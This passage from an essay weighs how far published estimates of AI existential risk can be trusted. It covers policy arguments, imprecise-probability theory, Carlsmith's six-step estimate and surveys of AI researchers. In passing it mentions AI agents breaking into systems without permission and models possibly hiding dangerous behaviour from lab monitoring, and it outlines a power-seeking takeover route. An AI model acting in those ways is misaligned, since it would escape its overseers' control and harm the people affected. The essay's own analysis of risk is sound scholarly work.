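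Governments regularly have to take sides in disputes of that sort, and the science on any new danger is controversial at first. If they always waited for the controversy to end, they would act late on every new danger, and they would never act on one that killed everybody before then. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their essay that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

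Their argument is stronger when they describe what officials would do with a number. If a government multiplied even a 1% risk by billions of lives, it could justify raising safety spending by orders of magnitude or stopping AI development. With 0.01%, the case would be a hundred times weaker, and nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth. People also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. That puts their own limit for optimism at about 0.015%, which readers would not have guessed from the word "optimist".

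A government might not know what to do even if it had a correct p(doom). Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay saw a similar gap in p(doom). Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, then how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) of 10% could therefore mean a huge danger that people will mostly deal with or a smaller one that they will ignore, which call for different responses from a government.

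### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Governments could strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, collect reports of AI accidents, protect whistle-blowers and hire more technical experts. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a single failure or abuse could then do enormous damage.

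Most people who worry about extinction would support every item on that list. The disagreement is over policies that are worth their cost only if the risk is real. In the expected-value test for a safety programme, *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *f* the fraction of the risk that the programme removes, *V* the value at stake and *C* the cost. Add *B* for the benefits the programme would bring even if AI posed no existential risk, and it is worth funding if

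*p* × *f* × *V* + *B* > *C*.

Narayanan and Kapoor require only that *B* > *C*, so existential risk does not affect the decision. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion, brings $600 million in other benefits and would remove 1% of the risk. It fails their test. But if the eight billion lives at stake are worth $80 quadrillion, the programme is worth funding as long as the chance of catastrophe is above one in two million.

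They would call this a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. With stakes that high, the calculation can justify almost any programme whose supporters say it might help, which is a good reason to distrust it. But a government that gives the risk no weight is also making a judgement about it, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no better method for justifying zero than Hubinger has for justifying 10%.

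Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is small, but thought they should also help if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their claim rests on a reason, the danger of concentrating power, rather than on a probability, but people who want restrictions also have reasons.

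Governments act on expert judgement about unprecedented events. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb made from uranium was "conceivable". He gave no probability, and Roosevelt set up a committee whose first budget for experiments was $6,000. In 2011 President Obama ordered a raid on a house in Pakistan after his advisers gave him odds from well under 50% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living there.

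Neither decision restricted what citizens could do, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both. The lockdowns of 2020 did restrict citizens, as a ban on AI development would, but governments then could compare epidemics and count deaths. A government that halted AI development would impose large losses based on evidence more like Einstein's. These precedents support acting on an unquantified warning, starting with cheap measures and spending more as the evidence improves, but they don't support going straight to a ban.

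### The argument over Hubinger's estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". In September 2026, Hubinger's estimate of above 10% started a public argument about where its authority came from. Shendruk thought it came from Hubinger's reputation, and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to go on. Gold does not object to warnings, as long as they come without made-up numbers.

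Bryan Cantrill, an engineer whose company builds computers, wrote about a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students pulled out cables and lost their work, and some didn't believe the pranksters' confession. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) argues that because the public has to trust experts about technology, experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He adds that when many experts are frightened, their number can look like evidence, even if they caught the fear from one another.

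The standard defence is that a probability only reports how uncertain the speaker is. Hubinger did write "I personally think". In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) explains that among rationalists, "a 20% chance" of extinction means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". But he doesn't think this excuses lab employees who speak to the public. Most probabilities people hear, such as the odds for surgery, come from a known procedure. If a financial adviser gave a client's portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry, however sincere the guess.

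Hubinger has a better defence in the rest of his post, which Newport quotes. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He heads that research, so he is well placed to know whether a plan exists and what his colleagues believe. One colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. People outside the labs have an interest in knowing this, even if everyone inside is wrong about the risk.

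If Hubinger had followed Gold's advice, he would have left out how worried he was. Gold himself writes that AI poses serious risks, as any technology this powerful does. A researcher who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction but said only what Gold says would mislead the public more than Hubinger did. Cantrill's prank is also a poor comparison, because Cantrill knew there was no virus.

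Many people doubted that Hubinger was sincere. Axios reports that some took his post as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Anthropic's staff also continued to build the technology, but that doesn't show they were lying about their fears. Goedecke explains that many AI researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop anyone else from building another. If someone believes that and trusts their own lab more than its rivals, their fear gives them a reason to work faster, though this reasoning may be dangerous.

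Cantrill's case for calm also depends on a forecast. He argues that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people permit, and that robots don't seem to be improving fast enough for extinction within a decade. He knows a lot about computers, but he has no record of predicting this either. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can get into systems without the owners' permission.

The critics are right about how the public interprets a "10%" given without explanation, and Hubinger could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by adding a sentence about how he arrived at the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is closer to this than to Gold's, because they ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing.

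### Where Hassabis parts from the critics

Hassabis already follows Gold's advice to warn people without giving a number, as he did when he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with that statement but call it "admirably blunt" for leaving out the numbers. Hassabis sees the lack of an estimate as a reason to act quickly. He wants much more safety research and a standards body to test the most capable models. In 2025 he also suggested an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

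The two sides disagree more about timing than about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, giving governments time to watch for harm and respond. If they are right, waiting for evidence carries little risk, and a restriction adopted too early could do damage for years. Hassabis expects AGI by about 2029 and thinks people aren't giving themselves enough time to make it safe. If he is right, the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive too late to help. Governments can check over time which forecast is proving more accurate.

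Some of what Hassabis wants would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test anyway. Research restricts nobody, and government testing of new models could help prevent ordinary accidents and crimes. The institute that Gowers agreed to advise would also pass. But its founder, Tsimerman, admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, and such a treaty would fail the test.

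If Hassabis wants governments to impose costs on people who don't share his concern, he owes them an explanation, whether or not he gives a number. Like a numerical estimate, "probably non-negligible" is a judgement the public has to take on trust, and he helps lead an AI company whose smaller rivals might find new rules harder to afford. He could explain his judgement by pointing to what AI systems have done in tests and in the world, and by saying which results would make him want stricter rules and which would make him drop them.

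## The case for a range instead of a single number

Hassabis could give a range, as Legg did with "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", to tell people how worried he is without claiming to know an exact figure. Philosophers and statisticians have a theory of such answers, called imprecise probability, in which a range can fully describe what someone believes, even if they have no exact number in mind. It is the formal theory closest to Hassabis's view, but to use it he would have to say more than "non-zero".

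### Ellsberg's urn

The theory's best-known example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one marble at random. You choose between ticket 1 and ticket 2, and then between ticket 3 and ticket 4.

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Yellow |
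| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| 3 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| 4 | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Many people take ticket 1 and then ticket 4. Both have a known chance of winning (one in three for ticket 1 and two in three for ticket 4), while the chances for tickets 2 and 3 depend on the unknown mix. No single set of probabilities can explain these choices. Suppose the probabilities of red, blue and yellow are *r*, *b* and *y*. If you prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2 because you think it is more likely to win, then *r* > *b*. If you prefer ticket 4 to ticket 3 for the same reason, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*.

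Ellsberg called these people's behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and described them as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than people usually assume. It also describes a rival explanation, that people are suspicious because anyone who offers them a bet in real life probably has some advantage over them. A suspicious person could choose tickets 1 and 4 and still have exact credences.

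The urn example gives strong reason to think that knowing a chance is different from not knowing it, and that the difference can reasonably affect what people do, though it doesn't prove that anyone lacks an exact credence. The risk from AI is unknown, like the chance of drawing a blue marble, except that we at least know the chance of blue is no higher than two in three.

### A set of credences

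Imprecise probability replaces the single credence with a set of credences. For the urn, every member of the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities for blue take every value from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion about everything. You believe whatever they all agree on. An event's lower and upper bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives it.

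The bounds leave out some of what the committee knows. Blue and yellow each have a range of 0 to 2/3, but every member agrees that their probabilities add up to 2/3, so a member who gives blue 1/2 must give yellow 1/6.

In 1961 the statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned de Finetti's assumption that a person has one price for both buying and selling a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and Peter Walley later built a theory without it. In this theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, the lower bound of your probability range is the highest price you would pay for the ticket, and the upper bound is the lowest price at which you would sell it. If your range for a merger is 20% to 60%, you will buy the ticket for $0.20 or less, sell it for $0.60 or more, and do nothing in between.

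Separate buying and selling prices also protect you from a Dutch book. If your range for the merger going through is 20% to 60%, your range for it falling through must be 40% to 80%. A bookmaker who sells you both tickets loses money, getting at most $0.20 + $0.40 = $0.60 and paying out $1. One who buys both from you also loses, paying at least $0.60 + $0.80 = $1.40 and collecting $1. More generally, your buying prices meet the theory's standards of consistency if and only if they are the lower bounds of some set of probabilities.

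### Why evidence might support only a range

Someone might give a range because they find it hard to tell what they think, but the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a refusal to give a number may also come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary on the available evidence. Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, accused those who demand exact credences of "advocating false precision", which is almost exactly Hassabis's complaint about p(doom).

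*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr, 2019) quotes a good example of the problem from a 2010 paper by James Joyce. Suppose you are about to toss a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and you have no idea what bias yours has. If you treat every bias as equally likely, you get a 50% chance of heads, but you also commit yourself to a probability of exactly 17/101 that 100 tosses will produce fewer than 17 heads. That is 1/606 higher than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so you would have to think it a mistake to bet $100 on rolling a one rather than on getting fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubted that anyone knows enough about such a coin to say that.

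Treating all possibilities as equally likely can also give contradictory answers, as Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. His argument applies well to how fast AI will take off, one of Hassabis's three unknowns. Suppose you know only that AI will need between one and ten years to get from human level to far beyond it. If you treat every length of time as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. But you could just as well treat every speed as equally likely. Speed is one divided by the time, so it lies between 0.1 and 1, and a takeoff of less than two years has a speed above 0.5. The chance is then 0.5/0.9, or 56%. What you know doesn't favour either calculation, but a set of credences can include both answers.

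A range can also come from definite opinions. Suppose you are 80% confident that someone will build AGI by a certain date and 40% confident that safety methods will still be inadequate then. If you don't know how the two are related, the chance that both happen could be anything from 20% to 40%. It is 40% if safety methods are inadequate only in cases where someone builds AGI, and 20% if the two overlap as little as possible. You can multiply the two to get a single figure of 32% only if you assume they are independent.

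Levi thought that sets of probabilities were also the right way to represent disagreement, both within a group and within one person who finds opposing arguments persuasive. This suits Hassabis, who cites the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. If one expert puts the risk at 99% and another at 0.01%, Levi would keep both numbers and everything in between, since any of them might turn out to be the best way to settle the dispute. But you couldn't tell from the range alone why it was wide. Two good witnesses who contradict each other can produce the same range as no witnesses at all, so Hassabis would still need to explain whether he thinks the evidence is too scarce or too conflicting.

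One way to check whether a range describes Hassabis's belief better than a single number is to ask him which is more likely, an existential catastrophe from AI this century or drawing a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, 50 of them red. If he can't say because he thinks the two are exactly equally likely, changing the number of red balls to 51 will settle the matter. If he still can't say with 60 red balls, or 150, he isn't treating them as equally likely. He might have a credence that he can't identify by introspection, or he might have none. Either would fit what he told Fridman.

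### Why "non-zero" isn't enough

Hassabis wants research to define the risks more precisely. Whether that is possible depends on what range he starts from, because of how evidence changes probabilities. The rule is easiest to state in odds, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if doom is coming than if it isn't. Each committee member applies the rule to their own credence.

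Suppose the committee covers everything between 0 and 1, and evidence arrives that is ten times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. The member who was at 1% moves up to about 9%, but the member who was at 0.1% moves up to about 1% and takes their place. The same happens all along the scale, so the committee still covers everything between 0 and 1, and more or stronger evidence wouldn't change that. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

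A narrower range doesn't have this problem. If the range is 0.1% to 30%, the odds at the top are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten raises them to 4.3, which is a probability of 81%.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any new evidence | 0.1% | 30% |
| After evidence ten times likelier if doom is coming | 1% | 81% |
| After evidence ten times likelier if it isn't | 0.01% | 4% |

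If Hassabis believed only that the risk is "definitely non-zero", his call for research to define it would be pointless, though research to reduce it could still be worthwhile. He would be ruling out only a probability of exactly zero, and no evidence could narrow the range that remained. "Non-negligible" puts the bottom of his range clearly above zero, which makes the research useful if he also accepts an upper bound. Without one, the top of his range would stay near 100% however reassuring the results were. His public statements suggest bounds of about one in 20,000 and one in two. Evidence ten times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't would raise them to about one in 2,000 and 91%.

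Even so, research may not give him the kind of answer he hopes for. The alarming evidence in the table widens the range from about 30 percentage points to 80. Evidence multiplies the odds at both ends by the same number, so the odds at the top stay about 430 times those at the bottom. The range gets narrow in percentage points only near 0% or 100%. To bring all of it below 1%, researchers would need evidence more than 42 times as likely if doom isn't coming as if it is. This assumes that the committee agrees on the likelihood ratio. Experts who disagree about the risk often also disagree about what the evidence means, and then the range can widen further.

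Walley wasn't troubled by inertia. He called complete ignorance a "rather trivial state of uncertainty" and thought that nobody should expect to learn much from it, but that people who begin with even slightly more definite opinions can reach sensible conclusions. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of sets, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve it with rules that apply to the set as a whole. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, thinks the problem is much more general.

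*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains the difficulty with the easy solutions. People adopted ranges to believe only what the evidence supports, so if the evidence rules nothing out, anyone who leaves out the numbers near zero just to be able to learn has gone beyond the evidence. Hassabis therefore needs a reason for his lower bound, and he has a fairly good one unless he is almost certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. The gaps in their argument could support his upper bound.

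### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga thinks that perfectly rational people wouldn't have ranges of probabilities at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, begins with a case in which a range seems natural. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste seems justified, and a range like 10% to 80% seems much more reasonable. But Elga argues that nobody has explained how a person with such a range should act.

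He imagines someone offering you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, learn nothing about the weather between them, and care only about the money.

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Anyone with a single credence *p* in rain will accept at least one of the bets. On average, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive if *p* is below 60%, and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive if *p* is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if your credence is a range from 10% to 80%, bet A could be worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10, so it seems reasonable to refuse each of them. If you refuse both, you turn down $5 that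 the two bets together would have paid whether or not it rained.

You could avoid this by always betting according to the middle of your range, which is 45%. But then your price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be exactly $45, and Elga sees no point in objecting to exact credences if you are going to accept exact prices. You could also refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. Elga replies that bet B offers the same money for the same outcomes whether or not anyone offered you bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. In his view, rationality does not require you to stick to a plan.

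In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga later weakened his conclusion, accepting that a form of maximin avoids the objection. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across your range of probabilities is highest. A person who follows it and expects bet B will accept both bets. However, following the rule sometimes means paying to avoid learning something relevant.

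Other philosophers don't think refusing both bets is irrational. Levi expected this result and accepted it. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall called anyone who refused both sides of a bet a coward, and answered that "cowards may be rational". Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be ranked, however different they are, which seems too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a range could still describe someone's beliefs well even if there were no good rules for acting on it.

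That last reply is right, but it only helps Hassabis describe his belief, and he also wants to recommend what people should do. The practical danger in Elga's example comes from taking decisions one at a time. A government with a wide range might refuse to pay for a safety programme because the risk could be tiny, then refuse to speed up medical AI because the risk could be large, even if doing both would have left it better off whatever happened. The government can avoid this by considering the two decisions together. Elga's objection is therefore a weak reason for Hassabis to replace his range with a single number, though it is a good reason to be careful with ranges.

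### White's painted coin

Roger White's objection concerns learning rather than betting. Suppose you have no idea whether a statement is true. A friend who does know writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides the original markings, so you can't tell which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin. Before you look, the chance of heads is 50%.

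You look, and the statement is facing up. The coin therefore landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the statement, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If the denial had been facing up, you would have ended with the same range for heads. You therefore knew before looking that you would lose your definite credence in heads whichever side you saw. Philosophers call this widening dilation. White thinks it is absurd, because if you already know what you will believe after looking, you should believe it now.

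Defenders of ranges answer by imagining a group of people who disagree about the statement. They all start with a 50% credence in heads. After seeing the coin, they disagree about whether it landed heads, although none of them has reasoned badly. If a group can lose its agreement this way, it isn't so strange that a person with mixed opinions can too. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to ranges.

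Dilation, like inertia, is worst when the range runs from 0% to 100%. Suppose the statement on the coin is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and you give it a range of 0.1% to 30%. If the statement lands face up, your range for heads becomes 0.1% to 30%. If the denial lands face up, it becomes 70% to 99.9%. Both ranges are wider than the exact 50% you started with, but they are very different, and each is sensible for someone who thinks the statement is probably false.

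Real evidence about AI can have a similar effect. Suppose a lab reports half as many dangerous incidents as it did last year. Its models may have become safer, or they may have become better at hiding what they do. If you have no idea how good the lab's monitoring is, the report could reasonably make you more worried or less, and your range may widen. Hassabis could learn a lot in the five years he allowed for finding a better answer and still have to give a wider range, at least until people understand the evidence better.

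### How exact the endpoints are

Carr argues that ranges are as arbitrary as the numbers they are meant to replace. If no evidence shows that the right credence for toothpaste is 44% rather than 78%, it is hard to see how any could show that the right range is 20% to 80% rather than 20% to 80.001%. Anyone who replies that both ranges are acceptable has to explain why two different exact credences wouldn't be acceptable too. Using the full range whenever the objective chances are unknown would leave people with almost no useful opinions, because they rarely know those chances.

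A more promising answer is that the range has fuzzy edges, so that numbers near the middle count for more than numbers near the ends. (Lyon (2017) develops a model of vague credence along these lines.) But Carr points out that the weights can be used to calculate an average. Suppose Hassabis gives a weight of one quarter to a risk of 0.1%, one half to 5% and one quarter to 30%. His average is

0.25 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% ≈ 10%,

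and he has a p(doom) after all. Carr concludes that people facing unclear evidence can have exact credences as long as they are unsure whether those are the right ones. Ibrahim seems to think of a number for the risk in this way, as "just me guessing".

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that someone who used the average for every decision would be acting on a single credence again, and couldn't have Ellsberg's preference for known chances. It also defends stopping at ranges on practical grounds, since a description of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. Similarly, an engineer can ignore the Moon when calculating a cannonball's path but not when predicting the tides, and can ignore Venus for both.

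Walley usually treated a range as an incomplete description of a belief. If Hassabis said "somewhere between 0.1% and 30%", he would only be ruling out the numbers outside those bounds, so he could choose round figures far enough apart to be comfortable with them. Walley admitted that a range meant as a complete description would need the same fine distinctions as a single number. Carr's objection therefore works against the claim that evidence can require one particular range, but it has little force against a rough range given in an interview.

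Ranges are also harder to score than single numbers. Statisticians want a scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and the Brier score does this for single numbers. Teddy Seidenfeld and two colleagues proved that no rule that gives a range a single numerical score can fully do the same. This matters for weather forecasts, but much less for a forecast of extinction, which nobody could usefully score anyway. It does mean nobody could show that Hassabis had made his range wide just to be safe, so he would have to explain where each end came from.

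Risk analysts already have a format for expressing a probability as a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%. This means it is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as heads in one. The evaluator should then describe the knowledge behind the range and rate it as strong, moderate or weak. Hassabis could give a range for existential risk in the same way and rate the knowledge behind it as weak. Listeners would learn how worried he is and how little he trusts the estimate, without the range suggesting more precision than he has.

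He would need to think hardest about the lower bound. Lowering the top of the range from 30% to 25% would change very little, but lowering the bottom from 0.1% (one in 1,000) to one in 20,000 would make it 20 times smaller. In the earlier example, the $100 billion safety programme was worth funding only if the risk was above one in 8,000. With a lower bound of 0.1%, the whole committee would vote for it, but with a lower bound of one in 20,000, some members would vote against. Hassabis describes that end of the range only as "non-negligible", which could mean either number.

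## How the existing estimates were made, and how far they can be trusted

Hassabis told Fridman that he doesn't know how other people get their numbers, but the methods are less mysterious than he implies. Some researchers break the catastrophe into steps, guess the probability of each, and multiply the results. Others survey many experts, or bring together people who disagree and see whether argument changes their minds. In November 2026, a psychologist also asked AI models to estimate the risk.

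Hardly anyone estimates the risk by counting past cases. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that Laplace's law of succession puts the chance of human extinction within a century at about 1% at most. Under this law, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens on the next is 1/(*n* + 2). A hundred centuries of survival give 1/102, just under 1%, and the 3,000 or so centuries of our species' existence give about 0.03%. But nobody had advanced AI in any of those centuries, so surviving them is almost no evidence about the risk from AI.

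### Multiplying six guesses

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to build an estimate step by step, while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help carry them out, and then lose control of those systems. Carlsmith splits this route into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the claims before it are true.

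| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
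| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Because each probability already assumes the earlier claims, he can multiply them even though the claims are closely connected. But the result depends heavily on the guesses themselves. Ten percentage points is a small difference on questions like these, yet lowering every guess by that much would give 1.6%, and raising every guess by that much would give 12.7%, about eight times as much.

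Carlsmith is open about how imprecise his estimate is, so Hassabis's complaint about precision hardly applies to him. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%.

Two of the six claims have become easier to judge since 2021. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the incentives plainly exist, and systems of the kind Carlsmith describes are either here or look close. With the first two claims at 100% and the other four unchanged, the total is

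0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

This is a rough update, because whatever people have learned about AI since 2021 should change the other four numbers too.

The breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree. LeCun expects engineers to make advanced AI safe without great difficulty, so he might put the third claim at 5%, which would lower Carlsmith's total to 0.6%. Yudkowsky might put it at 95%, which would raise the total only to 12%. To conclude that doom is nearly certain, he must also be much surer than Carlsmith that unsafe systems would take control, and a critic could ask him to justify that.

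Yudkowsky objects to the method itself. He thinks anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any event look unlikely, and he calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% can give the conclusion of a six-step argument a probability of at most 53%, and that of a twelve-step argument at most 28%, however good the evidence is. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. A Trump who had got through four of the steps would have been a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was assessing in August. An event can also happen without one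 of the steps.

Carlsmith accepts all of these points. He treats his total as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit his six claims. But he replies that a shorter argument may only hide the steps, and that some events do need many things to happen. He also redid the calculation with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six claims and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

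The bias can also go the other way, depending on which outcome someone breaks down. Yudkowsky and Soares make survival look unlikely by listing the things that have to go right for people to survive, whereas Carlsmith lists the things that have to go wrong.

In a newer analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace several routes to catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, reckless competition between developers, and loss of control. They don't multiply general factors such as capability and autonomy, because they argue that this would hide how much the routes differ. For example, a person can do great harm with a system that has very little autonomy. They think every step of every route needs its own evidence, and they don't estimate a probability of extinction. Most of their objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's estimate because it covers only one route,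 but that also means his 5% isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

### Asking the researchers

The largest survey dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and is the source of the 14.4% that Grey and Segerie quote. The survey had three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one.

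| Cause and time limit in the question | People | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A reporter could fairly write that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, the median answer, or at 16%, the mean. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Researchers disagreed widely: the middle 90% of answers to the version of the question in the top row ran from 0% to 70%, so the median is not a figure most of them believe.

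The answers also depend on the question's wording in ways that are hard to justify. Naming loss of control as the cause doubled the median estimate, as it had in the much smaller 2022 survey. Adding a limit of 100 years did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

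Nearly all the participants also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run result. They gave "extremely bad" results, such as extinction, a mean of 9%. Assuming very capable AI should raise the figure, yet 9% is little more than half of 16.2%. Dividing 100% among several options may have led people to give less to the worst one.

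Questions about dates had the same problem. In the combined forecast, machines have an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but don't have an even chance of being able to do every job until 2116. Grace and colleagues conclude from such effects that even the average answers are not an accurate guide. They cite a far larger effect from another study, in which college graduates' typical estimate of existential risk from AI fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers' answers would vary less because of their expertise, but they didn't test this.

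Only 15% of the people they reached took part. The invitations were vague about the subject, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply, and the team found no sign of a large bias in who did. Suppose, though, that every one of the 85% who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%. The mean would then fall to

0.15 × 16.2% ≈ 2.4%.

So a low response rate could easily make the survey wrong about whether the average researcher's figure is 16% or 8%, but it can't mean that the true average is tiny.

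Estimates can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which people who had come to hear about AI risk answered almost the same question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% bracket, and the mean was 50.5%. Most of the tenfold gap between the two surveys' medians probably comes from the kind of person who goes to such an event, although the organisers also changed the wording slightly and offered brackets instead of a blank space, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

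AI researchers may not be the right people to ask, either. They know how the systems work, but Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Experts also fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. This may be because thinking about the question makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

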